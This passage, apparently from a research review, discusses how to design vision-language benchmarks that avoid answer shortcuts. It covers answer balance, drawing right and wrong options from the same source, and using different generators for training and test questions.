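where t is the text of a question, including any options, and y is an answer. For the rotation task, A is 25%. Balancing the answers over the whole dataset is not enough. If half of all answers are "yes", but questions about cars always have the answer "yes" and questions about giraffes always have the answer "no", A is 100%. The same reasoning applies to features in the picture. Rizzoli and colleagues varied colour, shape and size independently of position, whereas the pictures used for SpuriVerse tuning always made the obvious answer wrong.

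None of the four designs isolates the effect of balance. The two COCO training sets differed in size as well as balance, and a random sample of 1,296 COCO questions would have been a better control. The best separate test of balance is still by Goyal and colleagues, who retrained MCB on a balanced set of human-written questions that was the same size as the original set.

For multiple-choice questions, right and wrong answers should also come from the same source. The drawings meet this condition because every question offers all nine positions and each is right equally often. *V-GIFT*'s colour lists meet it too, since all five colours come from the same photograph. The point-matching task does not, because DINOv2 chooses the right point while the program chooses the wrong ones at random. If DINOv2 tends to choose distinctive places such as an eye, a model could learn to pick the most distinctive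 candidate without comparing the pictures. Kulgod and colleagues tested this condition most directly, by replacing Gemini's wrong answers with borrowed ones.

The test questions should come from a different generator than the training questions. This can reveal shortcuts, though not remove them, because patterns specific to one generator stop working. After training on drawings, the four models that write answers scored 96% to 100% on new drawings but 43% to 65% on photographs. Some of that drop is unrelated to shortcuts, since the untuned models also did worse on photographs. Hsieh and colleagues better isolated the generator's effect by testing the same caption models on the same kind of photographs with wrong captions from two sources.

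Researchers have therefore tested each condition at least partly by itself, but in different tasks and models. None of the four designs in this section varied the conditions independently and then compared scores with and without the image. The drawings would suit such an experiment because a program could make red objects appear more often at the top left without changing anything else.
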